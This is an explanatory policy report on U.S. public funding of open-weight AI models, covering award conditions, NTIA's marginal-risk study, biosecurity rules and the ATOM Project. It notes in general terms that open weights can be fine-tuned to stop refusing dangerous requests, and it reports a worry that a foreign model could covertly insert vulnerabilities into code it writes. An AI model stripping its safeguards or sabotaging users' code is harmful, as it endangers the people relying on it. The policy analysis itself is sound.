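# Publicly Funded American Open AI Models and Their Safety Obligations

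## What federal funding of an open model involves

A trained large language model is a file of numbers, called its weights or parameters. A model has open weights when its developer publishes that file, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The United States government has paid for such models since 2025. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds scientific research, announced that it would give $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. The chipmaker Nvidia would contribute another $77 million. In 2026 the Energy Department partnered with the company Arcee AI on a model called Genesis-Science-1.

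Recipients of federal research awards accept rules on bookkeeping, travel and the care of laboratory animals. Whether they also accept rules about the dangers of a model they publish, and what such rules could achieve, depends on how both open models and federal awards work.

### Open weights and fully open models

A developer can publish a model's weights and keep everything else private. People can then use and adapt the model, but they cannot see what went into it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code, documentation and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If a fully open model keeps getting a protein's function wrong, researchers can search the training data for the papers it learned from and rerun part of the training. With the weights alone, they can only study the finished model. NSF promised a "fully open suite" of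 models from the Ai2 project.

Developers can also provide access to a model without fully publishing it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), covers several ways to do this, including giving the weights only to vetted researchers and releasing a model's components gradually.

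Full publication cannot be undone. The developer can take the file off its own website, but it cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded, and anyone who has a copy can post it again.

Safeguards are also harder to maintain on an open model. A closed model stays on the company's computers, so the company can filter the requests users send, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts, and repair a weakness for every user at once. People do get around these protections with cleverly worded prompts, but the company can respond when they do. A model with open weights can run on a machine the developer does not control. The user can leave out the filtering software, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. NTIA noted that such fine-tuning takes much less money and skill than training a new model, and that it may be hard for others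 to detect unless the person uploads the altered version. A licence can forbid misuse, but it is hard to enforce when the developer cannot see the misuse. Developers can also try to make a model worse at dangerous tasks before they publish it. In 2024 NTIA judged that researchers had only a limited understanding of how well safeguards worked.

To keep a dangerous model out of circulation, a funder has to set requirements that the developer must meet before publishing the weights. These requirements are release conditions, such as a test, a review or a notice to the funder.

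### The forms of public support

Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code (*Money and Finance*), a federal agency uses a procurement contract when it is mainly buying something for the government's own direct use. When it is supporting a public purpose, it uses a cooperative agreement if it expects to be substantially involved in the work and a grant if it does not. An agency that wants a chatbot for its own staff would therefore sign a contract, while one that wants scientists everywhere to have a free model would normally use a grant or cooperative agreement.

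Under a grant, the recipient runs the project. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026) give the recipient "full responsibility for the conduct of the project", even when NSF offers advice. Under a cooperative agreement, the agency is more involved, and federal employees often work side by side with the recipient, according to the State Justice Institute's guidance for applicants, *What is the difference between a grant award and a cooperative agreement?* OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences* shows that the Energy Department's Office of Science makes the same distinction.

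Involvement gives an agency more chances to raise concerns about a model, but the agency can veto the model's release only if the agreement allows it.

An agency can also give computing time on a government supercomputer or on rented machines. Training a large model takes so much computing that this help can be worth millions of dollars. The conditions on it are likely to be in the agreement that governs use of the machine, so a search of grant records could miss them.

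Finally, an agency and a company may simply announce a partnership. There may be a signed agreement with detailed duties behind the announcement, or very little. If neither side publishes a document, outsiders cannot tell whether the partnership includes a safety condition. Finding one in a published agreement would confirm that it does, but only reading the whole agreement and finding none would show that it does not.

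### Where a condition can sit

An award condition is a duty that the recipient accepts in return for public money. It can appear in a statute, an agency's general terms, the call for proposals, or the individual agreement.

The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the statute that authorizes a program above federal regulations, and regulations above agency guidance and the terms of the award. Congress can use a statute to attach a duty to a single program or to all federal research money. A legislature can also regulate developers directly, whether or not they take public funds, as several AI laws do for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Laws that regulate developers directly carry their own penalties. The most important regulation for awards is the Uniform Guidance, a government-wide set of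 rules on managing grants and cooperative agreements.

An agency's general terms apply the same duties to thousands of recipients. NSF keeps separate sets for grants and for cooperative agreements. NSF's *Award Terms and Conditions* lists four versions of each since October 2024, and the award notice specifies which one applies. A reader who consults the wrong set or version can easily misjudge what a developer owes.

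A call for proposals can add duties that apply only to that competition. For example, one 2026 NSF call includes the line "Additional award conditions apply" and refers applicants to the full text. An agency can enforce such duties during selection by rejecting proposals that do not meet them. After selection, the duties bind the recipient if the award notice incorporates the call.

The individual agreement can add to all of this or depart from parts of it. Under NSF's grant conditions, a special condition in the award notice prevails over the general terms wherever they conflict. For cooperative agreements in NSF's mid-scale research infrastructure program, which funds the Ai2 project, *Cooperative Agreement Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026) similarly applies the general terms unless a special award condition provides otherwise. The general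 terms, which are public on NSF's website, are therefore not enough to establish what a particular developer promised. They do not mention model risk, which is evidence about NSF's usual practice but weaker evidence about any single award.

Enforcement works in much the same way wherever the duty sits. Under the federal rule reproduced in eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, an agency facing a breach can begin by imposing specific conditions on the recipient. If that cannot cure the problem, the agency can:

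- withhold payments until the recipient corrects the fault
- refuse to cover the costs of the offending activity
- suspend or end the award
- start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards
- refuse further money for the project
- pursue any other remedy the law allows

Before suspending or terminating a grant, NSF normally tells the recipient what is wrong and allows time to fix it, but it can act immediately to protect the government's interests.

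Nearly all of these remedies are financial. They are a serious threat to a nonprofit in the second year of a five-year award, but a much smaller one to a company that has already received its last payment. None of the remedies can retrieve a model's files once they have been published.

An agency can also end an award when the recipient has done nothing wrong. Current rules allow this, where the law permits it, if the award no longer serves program goals or agency priorities. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget and 41 other agencies proposed to widen this power. Under the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service, an agency could end an award whenever it judged that doing so was in its own interest, and political appointees would review awards before agencies made them. Congress has blocked the change for now. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze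 Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the president signed the block on September 2 as part of a stopgap spending law that runs to December 11, 2026.

NSF was revising its own policy guide at the time and announced the draft in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It has since removed the provisions that rested only on the blocked proposal, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rule. A wider power to terminate awards would give funders more leverage over developers on every subject, including safety, but would not require anyone to test a model.

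### Duties to publish, to evaluate and to withhold

Official documents on open models contain plenty of obligations, and it is easy to take one kind for another.

A duty to publish requires the recipient to make results available, and NSF has long had such duties for papers and data. Under NSF's *Policies and Procedures*, researchers must deposit accepted manuscripts in a public repository by the time of publication and should share the datasets behind their papers. The grant conditions only encourage recipients to share software. An award for a fully open model goes further, because the published model is what the government is paying for.

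A duty to evaluate risk requires the developer to find out whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Two related duties can look similar. A content-safety evaluation checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and avoids toxic language, which reveals little about what the model could do after someone has removed the refusals. An information-security duty protects the project's own computers, so a developer could meet it and still publish a dangerous model. Under NSF's infrastructure terms, for example, the recipient must send NSF a summary of its security program, including risk assessment and plans for notification after a breach, within 90 days of the start of the award.

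A duty to withhold or delay blocks publication or postpones it until something else has happened. NSF's grant conditions come close to imposing such a duty. The agency intends its awards for research that can be made public, but a lead researcher who fears that some results may be classifiable should promptly notify NSF. The infrastructure terms impose a much firmer restriction, though not on publication. A recipient may not begin any activity that could fall under federal environmental law until NSF confirms in writing that the agency has met its own obligations under that law. A release condition for model weights could take the same form, with uploading the weights as the activity that must wait for written confirmation.

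An evaluation protects the public only if someone has the authority, and preferably the obligation, to act on a bad result. Suppose a funder requires only that a developer test whether its model helps people write malicious software. The developer could find that the model helps a good deal, report the result, and upload the weights the next morning, and it would have met the funder's requirements. If the award also contains a duty to publish, the developer might even breach it by withholding the model.

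### Marginal risk and the 2024 NTIA study

The usual way to judge whether a result is bad enough to justify holding a model back is to look at marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible.

In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand novices try to break into a test network. With search engines and ordinary software, 20 succeed. With open models that anyone can already download, 40 do. With a company's new model, 42 succeed when they use it through the company's monitored service, and 50 succeed when they have the weights on their own machines. The marginal risk of publishing the weights is the 8 break-ins beyond the 42 achieved through the monitored service, the most effective alternative.

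NTIA based its study on this comparison. It counted a risk from open weights as marginal if that risk was greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technologies and lesser AI models, and from weights already in circulation.

The method stops regulators from blaming open models for harms that a search engine makes just as easy. One weakness is that if a rival in the same example publishes an equally capable model first, the marginal risk of the company's release falls to zero, although 50 novices still break in. Ten developers could also each add a single break-in and truthfully call their own contribution negligible. NTIA recognized part of this problem and cautioned that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to distribute another.

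NTIA published the study on July 30, 2024, in response to an executive order on AI. The agency found that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It thought future models might, especially those trained on specialized data. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. It also found that open weights benefit safety by letting academics and other outsiders study models they could not afford to build.

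In its study, NTIA noted that researchers mostly test models that are already public, so proof that a model's weights should have stayed private may arrive only after their release. It suggested watching the leading closed models for early warning, because it expected open models to match them within months or years. It also acknowledged that its mandate left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which included many capable open ones.

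NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them. The government would collect evidence and keep the option of acting later. Since then, the federal government has gone from monitoring open models to promoting and paying for them, and NSF presented its award to Ai2 as a way of carrying out the White House's AI Action Plan.

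## Risk rules in federally funded research up to mid-2025

Federal science agencies had long attached safety duties to research money, mostly in biology, before the government began paying for open models. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, makes its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA a condition of award. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of these guidelines with a proposed replacement, institutions that do such work with NIH support must register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents within 30 days. The replacement would also be a condition of award and would cover biohazards more generally, but only for research in laboratory settings. Neither version covers AI models trained on a computing cluster.

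The rules on dual-use research are more relevant to the problem of open weights. Such research has legitimate aims, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm, so the rules address the spread of knowledge as well as accidents.

### The 2024 policy on dual-use research

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which merged three earlier policies and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. It divides the research it covers into two categories.

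To fall into Category 1, "dual use research of concern", research must involve a listed pathogen or toxin, and experts must reasonably expect one of nine outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or is harder to detect. The institution or the agency must also judge that someone could misapply the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

Category 2 is narrower and covers more dangerous research. It applies to work that experts would expect to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans, and to work that recreates or uses an extinct pathogen of this kind. For both categories, experts need only see a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome.

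Suppose a university laboratory wants federal money to alter a bird flu virus in a way that may help it spread between mammals. The review would go as follows:

1. The lead researcher compares the plan with the policy's criteria and flags it in the proposal.
2. The agency puts the proposal through ordinary scientific review. If it is considering funding the work, it notifies the university.
3. A university committee of at least five people decides whether the work falls into either category. The agency checks the committee's answer.
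4. If the work is covered, the committee and the researcher weigh its risks against its benefits. They also draft a risk mitigation plan for both the experiments and the communication of the results.
5. The funding agency reviews Category 1 work itself. Category 2 work goes to a panel at department level, whose officials do not report directly to the head of the office that may pay for it.
6. The experiments can begin only after the agency has decided that the benefits justify the risks and has approved the plan.

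The agency should finish its review within 90 days where practicable. For Category 2 research, an official at assistant secretary level or equivalent makes the final decision, and the department's panel must be satisfied that no safer method would answer the research question equally well. If a project falls into either category after it starts, the researcher must stop, notify the agency and go back to the committee.

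Agencies must make compliance a condition of funding. If a researcher or institution breaks the rules, the agency can suspend, limit or end the funding. The institution can also lose future federal money for its other life-science research, which gives university administrators a strong reason to supervise their laboratories.

The policy comes close to setting a release condition. It requires a risk evaluation, gives an official the authority to act on a bad result, and requires researchers to follow the approved plan when they publish. It also covers cases in which a committee sees no adequate safeguard except withholding the research entirely.

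### How the policy treats computational models

The same laboratory might submit a second proposal, this time to train a model that predicts which mutations help flu viruses spread and then publish the weights. This would be life-science research, because the policy's definition of life sciences includes bioinformatics. But it would fall into neither category, because both require research with a biological agent and this project uses only data.

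In a part headed "Voluntary Guidance", the U.S. government's 2024 policy "encourages institutional oversight of in silico research", meaning research done on computers, when the work could produce models that directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. It advises institutions to consider whether to do the research at all and, where appropriate, to plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly. Institutions can ignore this advice without breaching the policy, and following it does not bring a project under the policy's binding requirements.

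Even the voluntary guidance is a poor fit for a general-purpose language model for scientists. Such a model could help someone plan or troubleshoot a dangerous experiment without directly designing a pathogen.

In April 2025 the Center for Health Security (2025), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that Congress extend federal dual-use oversight to computational (in silico) research and to the private sector. Covering computational research could bring some model weights under the rules, and covering the private sector could reach companies that build models without federal grants. The center also wanted standards for evaluating biological risks from AI and a process for deciding whether to limit some sensitive biological datasets to approved users.

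### The May 2025 order and its successor

On May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). Institutions had already prepared for the 2024 requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In the meantime, agencies were to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or more transmissible in ways that could have significant consequences for society.

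The order toughened the penalties. It required agencies to include in every life-science grant or contract a term making compliance "material to the Government's payment decisions". That phrase refers to the False Claims Act, under which a recipient who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss. An agency could also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, end current funding immediately, and bar the offender from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order defined the dangerous work as research on an infectious agent or toxin and had no provision on computational models.

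OSTP approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after its deadline. The new policy drops the lists of agents and defines covered research by its likely outcomes. Agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project could become such research, a single independent body for the whole government must review it before an agency funds it.

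Applicants for life-science funding must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either group, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A researcher whose project may have come to fall into the prohibited group must stop it and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The new policy is more explicit about computational work than the 2024 one, and more permissive. It applies when a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous organism that came out of computational work. But it does not ban purely computational research, even when the aim is to design new biological agents, as long as no "entity of concern" takes part. The policy omits the 2024 advice that institutions oversee such research. Instead, OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences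 policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) says the policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects.

The laboratory with the flu model would probably still have to state that its project was not gain-of-function research, because the new definition of life sciences also includes bioinformatics. It could then publish the weights without review under the policy. The exception for entities of concern would change little. It covers research conducted in a country of concern, such as China, or elsewhere abroad by certain institutions and individuals. It restricts who may take part in the research but does not stop anyone in those countries from downloading the finished model.

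In early December 2026 the new system was still in transition. Under the U.S. government's timetable, agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees, and agencies should add the new award terms by then. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and review procedures are in place. NIH told researchers in a July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it was still working out with other agencies how to carry out the policy.

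A summary by ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, describes the new rules as a single standard that replaces several complex and subjective policies. But some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). This disagreement over clarity matters little for AI models, because the sentence on purely computational research is one of the clearer ones in the rules.

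### Ethical and societal risk in NSF proposals

Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 covers proposals to NSF in any field, not just biology. Its text is in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Congress reasoned that some emerging research has ethical, social, safety and security implications that might be apparent even at the basic research stage. It gave NSF's director until August 9, 2024 to revise the proposal instructions to require applicants to include ethical and societal considerations wherever these applied. The director must evaluate what applicants write and take it into account in award decisions "as deemed necessary".

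The law lists what an applicant may cover:

- readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society, including ways the research could enable products or technologies that cause significant harm, intentionally or not
- a statement that no such implications are apparent, as an alternative to listing risks
- technical or social solutions that could reduce the risks, with a plan for using them where appropriate
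- partnerships that could help limit the harm and increase the benefits

An applicant proposing an open model could use such a section to explain how people might misuse the weights and what tests the team would run before publishing them. But the law would not require this detail. NSF "shall" revise its instructions, but applicants "may" include the listed items, one of which is a statement that there is nothing to report. Applicants would also be writing before the model existed and could be tested. After that, NSF only has to encourage recipients to update their assessments in annual reports, and this section of the law does not make publication depend on what they report.

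On August 27, 2024, eighteen days after the deadline, NSF published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), which had seven questions for the public. One was about research outcomes that could cause significant harm in the foreseeable future, and another was about how to include such considerations in proposal instructions and merit review, NSF's process for judging proposals. NSF later extended the closing date from November 15 to December 13. It said only that it would use the answers "at its discretion", and it has since archived the request.

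Some respondents already had experience with this kind of review. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, replied jointly with scholars from Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. Since 2020, that program has helped researchers consider and reduce risks to society outside the remit of the boards that protect human research subjects. COGR, an association of research institutions, encouraged NSF to see whether it could adapt existing risk-assessment processes to new risks.

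There is little sign that NSF then changed its instructions. Its current proposal guide, version 24-1, predates the request. In December 2024 the agency drafted a successor, the *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2024). The draft's table of contents has headings for mentoring plans, data sharing, Antarctic logistics and dual-use research in the life sciences, but no separate heading for ethical or societal risk. NSF kept version 24-1 instead and has amended it through supplements.

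NSF did carry out other parts of the same law. In version 24-1, it added requirements to report foreign financial support. In a supplement, it barred awards to universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-backed language and culture centers, unless NSF grants a waiver.

In the summer of 2026, NSF asked for comments on its draft replacement for the guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarizes the main changes for FASEB, a federation of biological research societies. The draft replaces the term "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function" and adds material on research security and scientific integrity. The summary does not mention a societal-risk statement, but it covers only selected changes. The comment period closed on August 24, according to *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely,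 2026).

NSF could still cover the subject without a separate heading, for example in its instructions for the project description or in its "broader impacts" criterion, which concerns a project's benefits to society. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that NSF has not introduced the statement Congress called for.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Federal funders have also used their money to change how researchers buy synthetic DNA. Companies make this DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Those that screen orders check whether the sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is legitimate. OSTP's 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening describes a process for this screening. It covers purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA as well as the benchtop machines that make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's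 *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

The framework restricted where recipients of federal research funding could get synthetic DNA and RNA, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company that wants to sell to those laboratories therefore has a commercial reason to screen its orders, even if no law requires it to.

The White House order of May 2025 kept this approach. It instructed all agencies that fund life-science research to ensure that purchases go through providers or manufacturers that follow the framework, and applied its new penalties to this duty. It also gave OSTP 90 days, until early August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not cover DNA screening.

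Conditions on federal funding do not apply to people who buy synthetic DNA with private money. In June 2026, leading technology executives and scientists signed a letter calling on lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online orders of synthetic DNA. According to Nextgov, the signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons.

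An agency that funds AI could use the same method by requiring developers to have their models tested by an evaluator that meets a published standard, so the agency would not need to run the tests itself. But the evaluator could not hold back a model unless the award allowed it, whereas a DNA company can refuse a suspicious order. The test would also be harder to design, because there is no reference list for model weights comparable to the known pathogen sequences that a company can check DNA orders against.

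### Rules that favor publication

Other federal rules push researchers to share their work. The section of the U.S. Code immediately after the one on research ethics directs NSF to facilitate public access to research products, "including data, software, and code", from the projects it supports. The text does not mention model weights, but data and code are a large part of what makes a model fully open. NSF must apply the provision consistently with existing law on privacy, intellectual property and security.

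Agencies have recently strengthened their rules on access to papers and data. Since July 1, 2025, NIH has required authors to make accepted manuscripts public as soon as the journal publishes the article, according to Chapman University's *Proposal Preparation Updates From Federal Sponsors*. NSF used to allow a delay of up to 12 months but removed it in a January 2026 supplement, according to NEOMED's *NSF proposal and award policies and procedures update* (2026). The supplement also revised NSF's rules on sharing results and on data management plans, as Akashian (2026) reported for the University of Massachusetts Lowell. A draft replacement for NSF's guide would also require researchers to deposit the datasets underlying their papers immediately, according to Cobb.

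NSF applicants must plan how they will share their data, but outside the life sciences there appears to be no equally general duty to plan for the harm that sharing could cause.

Under the Uniform Guidance, a recipient may claim copyright in work it develops under an award, but the agency keeps a royalty-free, irrevocable right to reproduce, publish or otherwise use that work for federal purposes, and to authorize others to do so. The government has a similar right to data produced under the award. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. If weights count as copyrighted work or as data, an agency could in principle publish a funded model for a federal purpose even if its developer had decided to withhold it.

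## Summer 2025: the AI Action Plan and the ATOM Project

When NTIA advised the government in July 2024 to monitor open models without restricting them, Meta's Llama 3 was ahead of every open model from China. Within a year, Chinese open models had moved ahead. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model under a permissive licence in January 2025, and some commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment" for American AI. In testimony to Congress that April, Tim Fist of the think tank IFP called the phrase technically misleading, because DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the leading American models. But he also pointed out that China was now giving away near-frontier models worldwide.

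Two documents that summer argued for public support in response to this concern. The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, published the ATOM Project on August 4.

### The open-model passage in the Action Plan

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* is a set of recommendations to federal agencies and has no legal force of its own. A short passage, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", gives several reasons for government support. Startups can build on an open model without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and public bodies often have sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside vendor. Academic researchers need access to weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The White House also made a strategic argument that open models could become global standards, so the leading ones should be American.

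The passage recommends that agencies:

- help create a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without long contracts
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF program
- lay the foundations for running NAIRR permanently
- publish a new national plan for AI research and development
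- bring interested parties together, through NTIA, to get small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models

None of these recommendations calls for paying a developer to train an open model. The closest the plan comes is a separate passage on science, which favors long-term agreements with specialized research organizations that use AI. NSF's award to Ai2 three weeks later therefore went further than the plan's list.

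The plan attaches no risk condition to any of the five actions. Its only sentence about release calls the decision "fundamentally up to the developer". That was already true for a company spending its own money, but a public funder has to decide whether to keep some say over the release, and the plan gives no guidance on this. An agency could still have written a safety test into an award, but it would have had to justify the test on grounds not found in the plan.

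Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the plan's support for open models as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. That worry was about helping a rival country catch up, so it would apply to a harmless model as much as to one that could help someone make a weapon.

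### Safety tasks elsewhere in the plan

In another part of the plan, the White House warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers".

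The recommended partnerships require the developer's consent, so a developer would not have to submit a model, wait for the results or change its plans because of them. The recommendation also concerns "frontier" systems, a term it does not define, and a nonprofit's model well behind those of the leading companies would probably not count. The White House wanted the tests mainly as a forecast, since America was ahead and the risks in its best models would show what foreign adversaries were likely to have soon. This resembles the early warning that NTIA had suggested, but the plan does not connect CAISI's results to decisions about open releases.

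The plan gives NSF a part in a military-led research program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness, and calls for it to invest in testbeds for AI systems. These safety measures concern research and place no duty on the developers of models that NSF funds.

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House was willing to attach conditions to federal money. Agencies would contract only with language-model developers whose systems were free from "top-down ideological bias". Agencies with discretionary AI funding would consider a state's AI rules and limit funding if those rules might make the funding less effective. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose the non-sensitive, non-proprietary datasets that AI models use in their research.

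The plan also recommends one firm safety condition for funded institutions. Any institution that receives federal funding for scientific research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The condition could apply to a university that trains open models, but it would cover only the university's orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

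On November 5, 2026, the White House followed up with a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), recipients of federal life-science funding must now use certified suppliers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology will write the testing standards. The new policy is narrower than the 2025 recommendation, which covered institutions that received federal funding for any science. The Congressional Research Service adds that the policy's duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI model developers.

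### Lambert's case for public and private money

Lambert led work at Ai2 on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. On July 4, 2025, he launched a plan to counter DeepSeek's open models (Price, 2025, *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*). His proposal, *The American DeepSeek Project*, appeared in his newsletter, Interconnects. It called for building, within two years, a fully open model that would match the scale and performance of the best publicly available models of mid-2025. He estimated the cost at roughly $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing.

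He wanted to bring academic AI research back to American or Western models and to make sure that products did not have to depend on a few closed, for-profit systems. He also doubted that the West could rely on Chinese models, because nobody could ever prove that such a model was unable to insert vulnerabilities into the code it wrote. He thought such sabotage very unlikely in the near future, but did not think a little extra training could remove the underlying problem.

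A month later Lambert expanded the proposal into a manifesto on Interconnects, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, and renamed the campaign the ATOM Project. The manifesto relied heavily on figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. By August 2025 American and Chinese models had each reached about 300 million downloads there, but the Chinese total was growing faster. Models fine-tuned from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, made up more than 40% of new language models on the site each month. The share built on Llama had fallen from nearly 50% in late 2024 to 15%. The top ten open models on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, were all Chinese.

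Lambert attributed this to a lack of American competitors. By his count, China had at least five labs whose open models matched or beat the best American one, while the United States was relying on Meta. His headline recommendation was to maintain "at least one lab" devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He thought a cluster of this size would let a lab train models of 200 to 600 billion parameters while also running experiments. The ATOM Project's website later raised the demand to "multiple labs", though the body of the original manifesto had already called for several clusters and centers.

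The money was to come from companies, philanthropies and government agencies. Lambert wanted to concentrate it in a few large projects, because small ones would lack the computing power to train a leading model. He and the White House differed most on this point. The Action Plan relied on NAIRR and a better market for computing, which would spread resources across many researchers. Lambert supported NAIRR but thought such programs could not produce breakthrough models, and he wanted results in 6 to 12 months.

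Lambert ran the campaign alongside his job. He published in his own newsletter, called ATOM a community movement and said he was not raising funds or starting an organization. When he left Ai2 in June 2026, he recalled "weekend cram sessions for ATOM" in *Farewell Ai2* on Interconnects. But the campaign was not entirely separate from his employer. In the July proposal he had written "I want to do this at Ai2", and the signatories on the campaign's website include Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and a research director at Nvidia.

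Ten days after the manifesto appeared, Ai2 (2025) announced its $152 million award from NSF and Nvidia. The manifesto cannot have led to the award, because a federal competition of that size takes far longer than ten days. But Lambert was advocating a kind of spending that could benefit his employer, which is relevant when weighing his figures.

In November 2025 Lambert added a list of American developers to the website. According to the list, the United States had about as many laboratories releasing high-quality models as China, roughly 20, though many of the American models were smaller or had more restrictive licences. He named four developers to watch most closely: Ai2, Nvidia, Reflection and Arcee, which became the Energy Department's partner the following year. By July 2026, larger companies were making a similar case in Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*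 (2026).

### The adoption figures a year later

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) updated and extended the manifesto's data. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models and assigned each to a region by its developer's headquarters. The table shows cumulative downloads from Hugging Face.

| Region | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
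| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Chinese models also lead on other measures. By February 2026, 70% of new fine-tuned models and other adaptations were based on Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that runs models for paying users, Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months. Most of the growth in downloads came from Qwen, which had 942 million by March 2026, compared with 14.8 million for Ai2's models. Ai2's count seems to include only downloads since August 2025, while Qwen's goes back to 2023, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, which would still be very large.

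Downloads are a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from bots and automated software tests. A company can also download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems, and that their counts miss traffic on other sites. They trust the broad trend because their other data show it too. Those data are also incomplete, because OpenRouter gave them only the ten most-used models for each month.

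They date China's overtaking of the United States in downloads to late July 2025, close to when their method changed. Up to July 10, 2025, they used Hugging Face's figures for six large developers and filtered out suspicious spikes. From August they added their own counts, which cover every developer and are not filtered. The exact date is therefore uncertain, but a lead of more than 400 million downloads by March 2026 is much too large for the change in method to explain.

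Small models also dominate the totals. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads. To compare like with like, the report introduces a Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = D ÷ C

Here D is a model's download count a given number of days after release, and C is the tenth-highest count at the same age among leading models of similar size. A week after release, Qwen3.5-4B had about 166,000 downloads and C for its size class was about 24,000, so it scored roughly 7.

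By this measure, some large American models did very well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 in its own class. Part of OpenAI's score reflects weak competition, since the second most popular model of that size had about a sixth as many downloads. Still, private American companies were already producing popular large open models. The figures support Lambert's claim that China leads in adoption, but they are weaker evidence that American models need public money.

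### What the manifesto leaves out about danger

The manifesto's only general remark about the risks of open models is in its praise for the Action Plan. Lambert credits the White House with a much clearer view that the benefits of innovation and adoption "far outweigh the current measured risks". The plan's passage on open models makes no such comparison, because it lists benefits and does not discuss risks.

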